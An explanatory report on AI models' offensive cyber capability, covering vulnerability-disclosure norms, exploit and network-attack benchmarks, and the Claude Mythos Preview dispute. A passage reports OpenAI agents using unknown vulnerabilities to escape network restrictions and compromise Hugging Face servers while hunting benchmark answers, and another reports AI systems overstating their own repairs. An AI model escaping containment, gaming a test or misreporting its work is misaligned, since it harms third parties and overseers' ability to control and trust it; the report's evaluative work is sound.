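# Offensive AI cyber capability and the disclosure of vulnerability-discovery results

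## What is a software vulnerability, and how is one disclosed?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make the program do what its makers did not intend, such as hand over private files or run a stranger's instructions. Any large program has some. For decades, finding them was slow work for specialists, but AI systems now do it in bulk. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year, according to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*. The same finding can help both people who repair software and people who break into it, so it matters who learns of it first and how much they learn. The customs for disclosing vulnerabilities predate these AI systems, and some are now changing.

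### The life of one vulnerability

In an invented example, a small company sells a program that opens scanned documents, and offices, clinics and town halls use it. One of the company's programmers left out a check, so an attacker could use a specially prepared document to take control of the computer that opens it. For years, nobody knows about the flaw and nothing happens.

In March a researcher notices the omission, which is the vulnerability. To show that it matters, the researcher writes a short piece of code that takes advantage of it, called an exploit. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be most of the work. Project Zero (2019) says that its typical report needs substantial further research before anyone could use it in a real attack.

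At this point the company (the "vendor") has no patch, or corrected version, to send out. A vulnerability that attackers use, or could use, before a patch exists is called a zero-day. The researcher may not be the only one who knows about it. A criminal group could have found the same omission in January, and a second, independent find like this is called a rediscovery. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, reported that the team regularly learned of attackers who had already found and used a vulnerability it was reporting.

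The company releases a patch in late May, with a short notice. The vulnerability is now an n-day, meaning that it is public and patched but still open on every machine without the update. For many users the danger rises that day, because attackers study patches to learn what they fix. Silvanovich advises vendors to plan as if exploitation followed the patch immediately, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". The review *SoK* (2026) measured a slightly longer interval. Among vulnerabilities that the US government confirmed as under attack within 90 days of their public record, the median time from record to confirmation was two to five days in every year from 2022 to mid-2026. On that measure, AI has not visibly sped attackers up. But the interval was already so short in 2022 that it had little room to fall, and the measure leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

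Meanwhile, the offices' computers install the update overnight. The clinic got the program as a component of its scanner, so it has to wait for the scanner's maker to incorporate the fix. Project Zero's *Policy and Disclosure* (2025) named this delay the "upstream patch gap". One neglected computer in a back office of the town hall gets the update fourteen months later. The patch gap, the time between the release of a patch and its installation by users, runs here from one night to more than a year. Willis noted that finding or fixing a flaw makes a user no safer until the fix is on the user's own device.

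Attackers take advantage of the gap. Google's threat intelligence group counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reported in The Record. The group attributed the rise to quick exploitation of high-risk vulnerabilities rather than to a large increase in new zero-days.

### What the finder can do

Back in March, the researcher can keep quiet, tell the company, or tell everyone.

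The argument for keeping a vulnerability secret is that attackers may never find it if nobody mentions it. Some vendors also prefer secrecy because it spares them bad press, according to *Disclosure Choices*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors. There is little data on the results of secrecy because the vulnerabilities stay hidden. People who plan to exploit a vulnerability, or sell it to someone who will, also benefit from keeping it secret.

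Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maker about a vulnerability first, and the public only after a patch is released or a deadline passes. During the period in between, called the embargo, those who know about the flaw agree to keep it secret. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which the finder contacts the vendor directly or through an intermediary and commonly sets a fixed deadline, often 90 days. Some countries, including China, regulate parts of this process by law. The reasoning behind coordinated disclosure is that most users can do little about a flaw without a patch, so early publication exposes them for no gain. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued this in a 2001 essay that called the open publication of vulnerabilities "information anarchy". Culp's claim, as the security writer Bruce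 Schneier summed it up in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), was that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves.

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a vulnerability to everyone as early as possible, sometimes without telling the vendor first. Its classic defence is Schneier's 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. Schneier argues that secrecy makes sense only if attackers can't find vulnerabilities themselves and companies will pay to fix flaws that nobody has heard of. He thinks both assumptions are false. Attackers have shown that they can find secret vulnerabilities, and companies treat vulnerabilities largely as an externality, because the harm falls on other people. Users lose their files, while the vendor loses some reputation at most. Schneier concludes that vendors see vulnerabilities as a public-relations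 problem, and that getting them to release a patch requires making that problem worse.

Schneier supports this with the history of disclosure. When researchers reported flaws privately, companies ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical". Companies released patches once researchers published everything. Schneier does not object to coordinated disclosure, which was normal procedure by 2007, but he thinks it works only as long as the vendor knows that the finder can publish.

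Rich (2007) soon replied to Schneier's essay in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, objecting that most users lack the time and skill to protect themselves and must wait for the vendor anyway, so full disclosure helps attackers more than defenders. In an opposing article published alongside Schneier's, Marcus Ranum argued that disclosure had only fostered what the 2007 notice *seeking comments on disclosure articles* called a "grey-market economy in exploits".

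Rich's objection is right about the individual case, since a clinic without a patch is worse off once a vulnerability is published. Schneier's argument is about the long run, and it depends on how vendors behave without pressure. The evidence on that supports him. Google's researchers let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, and Project Zero recalls that many fixes took over six months and that some reports never led to one. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) complained that vendors were invoking "responsible disclosure", the older name for coordinated disclosure, to delay repairs for years. These accounts come from finders, who have a stake in the dispute, but vendors' behaviour once they faced deadlines also supports Schneier.

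### How 90 days became the norm, and why it is ending

Disclosure deadlines make Schneier's threat routine. CERT/CC (2000) announced in October 2000 that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch was available, barring special circumstances. Evans and colleagues proposed an upper limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely deployed software. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' finds to vendors, allowed 180 days and later cut that to 120, after nine years of its own data showed that vendors patched faster under deadlines, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*.

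Project Zero, founded in 2014, chose a 90-day disclosure deadline. Google (2015) then extended the rule to all its researchers, calling it a middle course that it felt was "reasonably calibrated for the current state of the industry". Google was judging what vendors could manage and did not base the deadline on an estimate of risk.

The rule soon caused controversy when Project Zero published vulnerabilities in Windows 8.1 and Apple's OS X at the 90-day mark, while Microsoft and Apple were still preparing patches (Middlebury, *Google updates disclosure policy after Windows OS X zero day controversy*, 2015). Chris Betz of Microsoft replied that publishing exploit details increases "the potential for attack for millions of customers" (Threatpost, *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*). Google kept the 90-day deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had a patch scheduled.

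Vendors got better at meeting Project Zero's 90-day deadline. They met it for 85% of the first 154 vulnerabilities they fixed, and by 2019 Willis reported a rate of 97.7%. From its founding to July 2025, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch. These rates probably make the deadline look somewhat more effective than it is, because Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. Other organizations also adopted the 90-day figure. OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a model text from an open-source security foundation, sets 90 days as the maximum, and CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* calls 45 to 90 days the normal range.

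Project Zero also replied to Betz that publishing a handful of unpatched flaws gives attackers little, because anyone skilled enough to turn a report into a reliable attack could have found another way in. That argument depended on how much work an attack took. In November 2026 Silvanovich wrote that language models have made finding and exploiting vulnerabilities faster, and have made it more likely that several parties will find the same one. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report in nearly every case, whether or not a patch exists, and no longer adds the 30 days it used to allow for installing the patch. The limit drops to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. A separate Google policy covers vulnerabilities already under attack, for which the deadline has been seven days.

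The AI developer Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later. From January 2027, it will shorten its disclosure timeline from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest. Anthropic explains that the old norms assumed vulnerabilities would be fixed at human speed and rarely rediscovered, and that neither assumption still holds.

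Whether vendors can keep up is uncertain. *SoK* finds no noticeable change in the time from report to fix across the industry. Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to deal with outside reports in 2026, so at that pace at least half would overrun a 30-day limit. They took 16 to 26 days to deal with reports that credit an AI system, which suggests they could handle other reports faster. But few vendors have Chrome's resources, and Silvanovich says the vendors she consulted feared that cutting the disclosure period immediately would reveal unfixed vulnerabilities to attackers, so Project Zero is shortening it in steps.

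### Bounties, CVE numbers and lists of attacks

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of vulnerabilities in a company's products. The company pays for valid reports made through the proper channel, usually on the condition that the details stay private while it works on a fix. The money gives finders a reason to come forward, including those who could sell the same knowledge to an attacker, though the bounty may pay less than the attacker would.

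The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has given publicly known vulnerabilities a common name since 1999. The MITRE Corporation runs it with US government funding, and authorised bodies, many of them vendors, assign the identifiers. Each record has a number and a short description, though the description can be left blank during an embargo. Vendors have wide discretion over reports about their own products and sometimes refuse to assign a number, and some numbered flaws turn out not to be real. A count of CVEs is therefore a rough measure of how many vulnerabilities people have found.

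The number of CVEs, though a rough measure, has jumped. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, and another tracker listed 97,664 a day later. The total for 2025 was 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the current CVEs to the use of AI to search for vulnerabilities.

A CVE number does not indicate whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability. Separate catalogues record exploited vulnerabilities, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the best known. CISA adds a CVE once it has reliable evidence of an attack, and sets a deadline for federal civilian agencies to deal with it, as 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* explains. 0dayNews' *KEV catalog comparison* lists 1,807 entries in CISA's catalogue and 92 in its European counterpart as of 30 November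 2026.

These lists are short because the organizations that compile them require strong proof of exploitation. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share it describes as stable. At that rate, attackers would exploit some 1,400 of this year's CVEs, nearly as many as CISA has listed since 2021. Any count of exploited vulnerabilities depends heavily on the standard of proof.

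### Two things called disclosure

So far, "disclosure" has meant telling people about a particular vulnerability. AI developers and researchers also disclose that a system can find vulnerabilities, and how well it does so. A published finding of this kind is a capability result. It may be a test score, or a count of the vulnerabilities the system found that doesn't identify any of them.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations early access for defence through a programme called Project Glasswing. In May, the policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, over 99% of which were unpatched when the news came out. The public learned of the ability long before it could learn of most of the flaws. In September, OpenAI rated its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra "Critical"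 on its own scale of dangerous capability, the first model to reach that level. The newsletter's September issue reported that the model had independently found two zero-days during testing.

The customs described above are poorly suited to capability results, since nobody can patch a model's ability to find flaws. An embargo makes sense for a vulnerability because the vendor can fix it, and the patch will eventually make the secret less dangerous.

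Some notices fall in between. Since July 2025 Project Zero has made public, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerns and when the deadline expires, but no technical details, as Willis (2025) announced. The team considers this safe because all complex software has vulnerabilities, so news of one more tells an attacker little. That reasoning is strongest when searching is expensive. It weakens if an attacker can have a model do the searching. (Reports of flaws in AI systems themselves, for which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a reporting system, are a separate matter.)

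When the invented company releases its patch in late May, both the clinic's technician and someone who wants the clinic's records read the notice. The attacker has to understand the flaw only once, while the defenders have to install the update on every machine. A vaguer notice would not help much, because Project Zero has seen attackers quickly work out the details from the patch itself, while defenders, who seldom have the resources for that kind of study, ask for more information. The company also cannot send the patch only to honest customers, since anyone can buy the program.

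## How good is AI at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities?

An attacker who wants a clinic's records needs a vulnerability, an exploit for it, and usually a way to get from the first computer to the one that holds the records. The software company's programmer must repair the vulnerable code without breaking the program. AI systems are not equally good at these tasks, and a high score on one is weak evidence of skill at the others.

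Many independent results come from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They usually test leading commercial models with outer safeguards switched off, so their scores measure what a model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

### Building an exploit

Building exploits is comparatively easy to measure because a tester can check whether an exploit works. ExploitBench, a leading test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Testers tell the model which vulnerability to use, so it doesn't have to find one, and it builds the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 capabilities it achieves, ranging from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice.

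CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), scored 21.4%.

These averages understate Mythos Preview's lead because they give points for half-built exploits, which may be of little use to an attacker. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that, in the benchmark's original results, Mythos Preview managed to run its own code on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 on two. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and the benchmark's team then verified the results. GPT-5.5's average in those runs works out at 27% or 34%, depending on the set-up, well below the 41% that CAISI measured. Mythos Preview stayed between 57% and 62%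 across both sets of tests. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore come from the software around them, but the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is too wide for that.

The gap between models is smaller on *ExploitGym*, a broader test of 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 managed to exploit 120 of these, and Mythos Preview 157. Those shares are low, but many of the vulnerabilities probably don't permit a full exploit. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports the ExploitGym team's estimate that 60–70% do. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of the exploitable ones.

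Newer models soon made ExploitBench less useful. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% but never managed to run its own code, which the best models did on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%.

OpenAI doubted that number because the vulnerabilities were public, so the model could have seen the answers in its training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, which concludes that the old test had stopped measuring the capability. Memorised answers may explain part of the drop, but the newer 20 may also be harder to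 exploit, since experts knew or strongly suspected that all of the original 41 allowed full control. Contamination can't explain the two zero-days mentioned earlier, which turned up when Astra used them in an exploit during this second test, because nobody had published anything about them.

### Attacking a whole network

AISI's simpler hacking tests are short exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Until April 2025, no model could complete any at the expert level. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, each exercise tests only one skill, while a real intrusion involves dozens of connected steps.

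AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and AISI had deliberately built a route through it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could yet say how it would perform against good defences.

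Within about a month, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial site, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By August even Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so the test no longer separated the best models from the rest.

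AISI responded with a much harder network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Nobody planted a way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit a path the designers had not intended.

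On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the Zero Energy network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer.

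The conditions still favoured the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its warnings.
- One of the operating system's security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
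- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small, had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. These differences make it hard to tell whether AI would do better or worse against a typical company. Some companies' networks are much messier than Zero Energy and would probably be easier to break into.

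The absence of defenders is probably the test's most important limitation. Fifteen hours of activity would give a competent security team a fair chance to notice something and cut off access. The configuration error weakens the claim that the models beat the design its reviewers had approved. It matters less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. Other limitations could make the test understate what the models can do. AISI thinks they might do better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering them, and it did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

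Some evidence comes from outside any simulation, because of an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards were working on ExploitGym. They used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get past the restrictions on their network access, and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the benchmark's solutions. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, count this as a demonstration of offensive capability as well as a failure of containment. It was a single incident, but nobody had arranged those systems to be broken into. (Attacks in which people used AI deliberately are a separate body of evidence.)

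### Finding vulnerabilities, and the dispute over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it claimed a large advance in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and they had three main pieces of evidence.

They first pointed out that no catastrophe had followed the release of GPT-5.5, which anyone could use and which seemed about as good as Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert exercises, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. CAISI later found GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on a similar set of exercises, 70.5% to 65.6%.

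AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, also reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased.

Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily audited in the world, and raised several false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

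In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Many people had seen no lead, and Epoch attributed this to how the models were compared. Several early comparisons used a weaker, pre-release version of Mythos Preview. Others relied on tests that both models had nearly maxed out, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

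That reply answers the argument from GPT-5.5 for exploits but not for discovery. Epoch found no good public test of discovery that the best models had not already saturated. The companies with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed far more vulnerabilities after they got it, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very capable at discovery, perhaps comparable to an elite human researcher, but that earlier models had already been very good at it. The new model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That can matter a good deal in practice, since people have to check what the model reports.

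AISLE's experiment is weaker than it first looks because the company showed the small models short pieces of code that it already knew to be faulty, with hints about what to look for. Searching a large program without hints is much harder. When Semgrep, another security company, gave several earlier models the relevant files and no hints, none identified either of the two vulnerabilities in the test.

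The curl result has held up better. After the maintainers had fixed what Mythos Preview found, AISLE reported six more vulnerabilities in curl, all with CVE numbers. Mythos Preview had missed these, so its result can't be explained by curl having almost nothing left to find. However, AISLE has a commercial interest in that comparison, and curl is only one program. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it too saw no new classes of vulnerability. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the security company XBOW found the model exceptionally good at reading code but dependent on access to a running system for its best results. Many vulnerabilities arise only from the way a system is configured, or from combining components that are each secure on their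 own.

Later models have settled the dispute about exploitation. Mythos Preview was a real jump, and GPT-6 Astra has since gone well past it. It remains unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities for the same money, but there is now better evidence that newer models do find more.

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested the model on 226 challenges using current software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. Astra solved 86, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Both models faced the same targets, so a bigger search effort across the industry can't explain the difference. However, the test doesn't measure discovery alone, because some challenges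 require finding a new vulnerability and others require only an exploit for a known one.

Irregular also found that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." This seems at odds with OpenAI's "Critical" rating. A model earns that rating if it can produce zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI reports that in tests led by its experts, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and built working exploits from them. AISI believes its Zero Energy results support the rating. Part of the disagreement may be over the meaning of "hardened", which has no common standard.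 By all these accounts, the models still have trouble with the best-protected targets but not with a large number of others.

With AI, a user needs hardly any skill to find the easiest vulnerabilities. In November 2026 a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a real vulnerability in an add-on for the website software WordPress in six hours (Otto 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). More than 40,000 sites use the add-on. A third party confirmed the report within a day, and the flaw received a CVE number. Otto doubts that the flaw will prove a major one, and we can't tell from one success how often such attempts fail. But free models are now enough to find some real vulnerabilities, and Otto reasons that thousands of other people must be discovering the same thing.

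### Repairing code

These abilities would worry defenders less if AI repaired vulnerabilities as well as it exploited them. In October 2026, Heldt and colleagues tested whether it does. They used five software environments with no public description or fix, so that no model could have looked up the solutions. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated, including some that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched. The fifth was a variant they had constructed. Seven AI systems tried both to exploit and to repair each flaw, and a fixed program, with no AI judge, scored the results from 0 to 1. A repair also had to keep the software working.

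| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower, by wider margins, in three. In two environments, no system earned any points for repair. Results also varied by system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600 for attack and 0.217 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher on repair (0.233) than on attack (0.133). Attack and repair have different criteria for success, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The researchers also chose software they knew well, so the environments are not a representative sample of software in general.

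A larger comparison used 209 vulnerabilities that were already public. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 and repaired 120. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it attacked, 175 to 161. GPT-5.5 attacked 40 more vulnerabilities than that older model but repaired only three more. An attack counted if it reproduced the visible effects of the flaw, which is much less than a full exploit, but the results are discouraging for anyone who expects each better model to help attackers and defenders equally.

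A repair can also stop one exploit without stopping others. Once the original exploit no longer worked, Heldt and colleagues tried further ones, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 later tests, or about 18%. Some of those tests ran before the defending system had finished its work, so the share for finished repairs could be different. In a separate experiment, an attacking system that could read each repair took turns with a defending one, and the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates the attacker's success, because a repair that broke the software also counted as a win for the attacker. The researchers checked only five rounds in detail.

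The systems were poor judges of their own repairs. In a random check of records, they claimed to have fully repaired an unpublished flaw in 12 cases with known scores, but nine of those repairs did not receive full marks. The researchers do not treat this as deliberate deception, but a software company still has to test AI-written patches before customers get them, which takes up some of the time that AI saves.

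Telling the systems where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments and left them unchanged in the other two. In a smaller experiment with the newer GPT-6 Sol, the same kind of hint improved one of nine repairs and made none worse, while it improved one of seven attacks and made two worse. These samples are far too small to establish that details help defenders more than attackers, but the results don't suggest the reverse.

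## What can an adversary learn from a published result?

A published result can be a single sentence or a working program. Suppose an AI system finds a vulnerability in the invented company's document reader. Someone could then publish any of these, listed from the least detail to the most:

- an announcement that AI systems can now find flaws in programs like this one
- a score or a cost, such as the price of one search
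- word that this document reader has a serious flaw, with no description of it
- the patch, along with the short notice, or advisory, that explains it
- a full technical account of the flaw
- a tool that exploits the flaw, or the AI model that found it

How much a published result gives away depends on who reads it. A state hacking team with its own AI researchers may learn nothing from a page that would teach a small criminal group a lot.

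### Hazards, and the people who can use them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined much of the vocabulary for this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In software, an exploit would be a data hazard. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which can be all that a well-prepared reader needs to cause harm. Bostrom notes that just showing that something can be built, such as a nuclear bomb, can make someone else more likely to succeed in building it.

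An *attention hazard* can arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has a vast number of ways to do harm to search through, and a warning that singles out the most effective ones shortens that search. Trying to suppress the information is also risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the information is valuable.

Bostrom catalogues the harms but does not weigh them against the benefits of publishing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to do so. It followed a dispute over OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator. Both sides borrowed arguments from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and critics replied that secrecy never protects anyone for long. Shevlane and Dafoe thought lessons from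 software security might not carry over to AI research, and proposed three questions to ask about any publication.

A published result helps attackers less if they would have discovered it themselves or got it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument among researchers that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because everyone in a field could use it at once. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

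**Can attackers absorb and apply it?** Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and expertise. Together with the previous question, this implies that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on the type of publication. A deep scientific insight helps strong groups that had almost reached it themselves, code helps weaker groups, and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train their own.

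Whether a published result helps build defences depends on what defenders already knew, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

Software vulnerabilities do well on these tests because a patch is often easy to write, removes the flaw completely and can be distributed over the internet, and because attackers could often have found the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. A capability result is similar to the lock weakness in that nobody can patch a model's ability. But people can still patch the individual vulnerabilities the model finds, so publishing the result can give defenders some help.

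### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples: a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a set of flaws in the Linux kernel that together gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. All of these already had patches. For many other vulnerabilities, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the unpublished details. The hash lets Anthropic prove later that it had the details in April, but nobody can work back from it to the flaw.

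The data hazard was therefore small, and mostly affected people who had not yet installed the patches. The attention hazard was modest too. The phrase "every major operating system" is too broad to shorten anyone's search, but the ages of the flaws showed that serious mistakes can remain in well-known code even after decades of review and millions of automated tests.

The idea hazard is harder to judge. Automated hacking was an old idea, and the US defence research agency DARPA had run a public contest in it ten years earlier. The new information was how well it now worked, which gave a government unsure whether to pay for such a system less reason to fear wasting its money. Anthropic also attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so rivals could infer that they might not need to train a model specially for hacking. But the leading laboratories were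 all already trying to build better coding models, so this probably changed few plans.

They would also have learned most of it soon. Epoch AI's estimate, described earlier, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, mainly in building exploits. A rival who extended the trend line would therefore have expected a model this good before the end of 2026, and learned of one some months early from the announcement. The announcement did not include the model or a recipe for training one, so only an organisation that could already train a leading model could copy it.

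That reasoning covers the most capable adversaries, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only those. Criminal groups are less likely to follow test scores, and a plausible guess is that the news prompted some of them to try the models they could already get.

Defenders gained in two ways. Eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others got access to the model, which Anthropic could have arranged privately. The public announcement also warned everyone else. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that governments, intelligence agencies and banks began asking Anthropic for access so that they could check their own systems. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, California's emergency services office (Cal OES) warned public bodies that gaps in patching and supplier oversight could now hurt them sooner. Both were responses to the news, but requesting access and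 issuing warnings don't by themselves make any computer safer.

### How China reacted

Chinese commentators took the announcement seriously. *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, found few observers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims, and described the mood as slightly grudging respect. A commentary in the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to describe the model without releasing it, arguing that people won't defend against a threat they don't know about. An anonymous security researcher told another outlet that Mythos mattered less as a stronger hacking tool than as a sign that attacks would soon require little skill. The researcher thought it made sense to let big companies check their own systems first.

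Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC were more worried. They pointed out that Project Glasswing excluded Chinese security companies, which would have to develop the technology and look for the vulnerabilities themselves. They overstated the exclusion in one respect, because anyone in China can install a public patch for open-source software. But Project Glasswing's partners could find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone published a patch.

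Chinese officials were also anxious. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says they feared that Mythos could become an offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. Before a September summit, they were drafting options in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies first. These included sanctions and adding American AI companies to a restricted list.

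None of this shows that the announcement redirected any offensive work. Good evidence would be a budget, an order or a research programme that began after 7 April and cited Mythos as a reason. ChinaTalk and The Next Web report no such evidence. IDC's analysts come closest, but they described a predicament and did not say that anyone had changed what they were doing.

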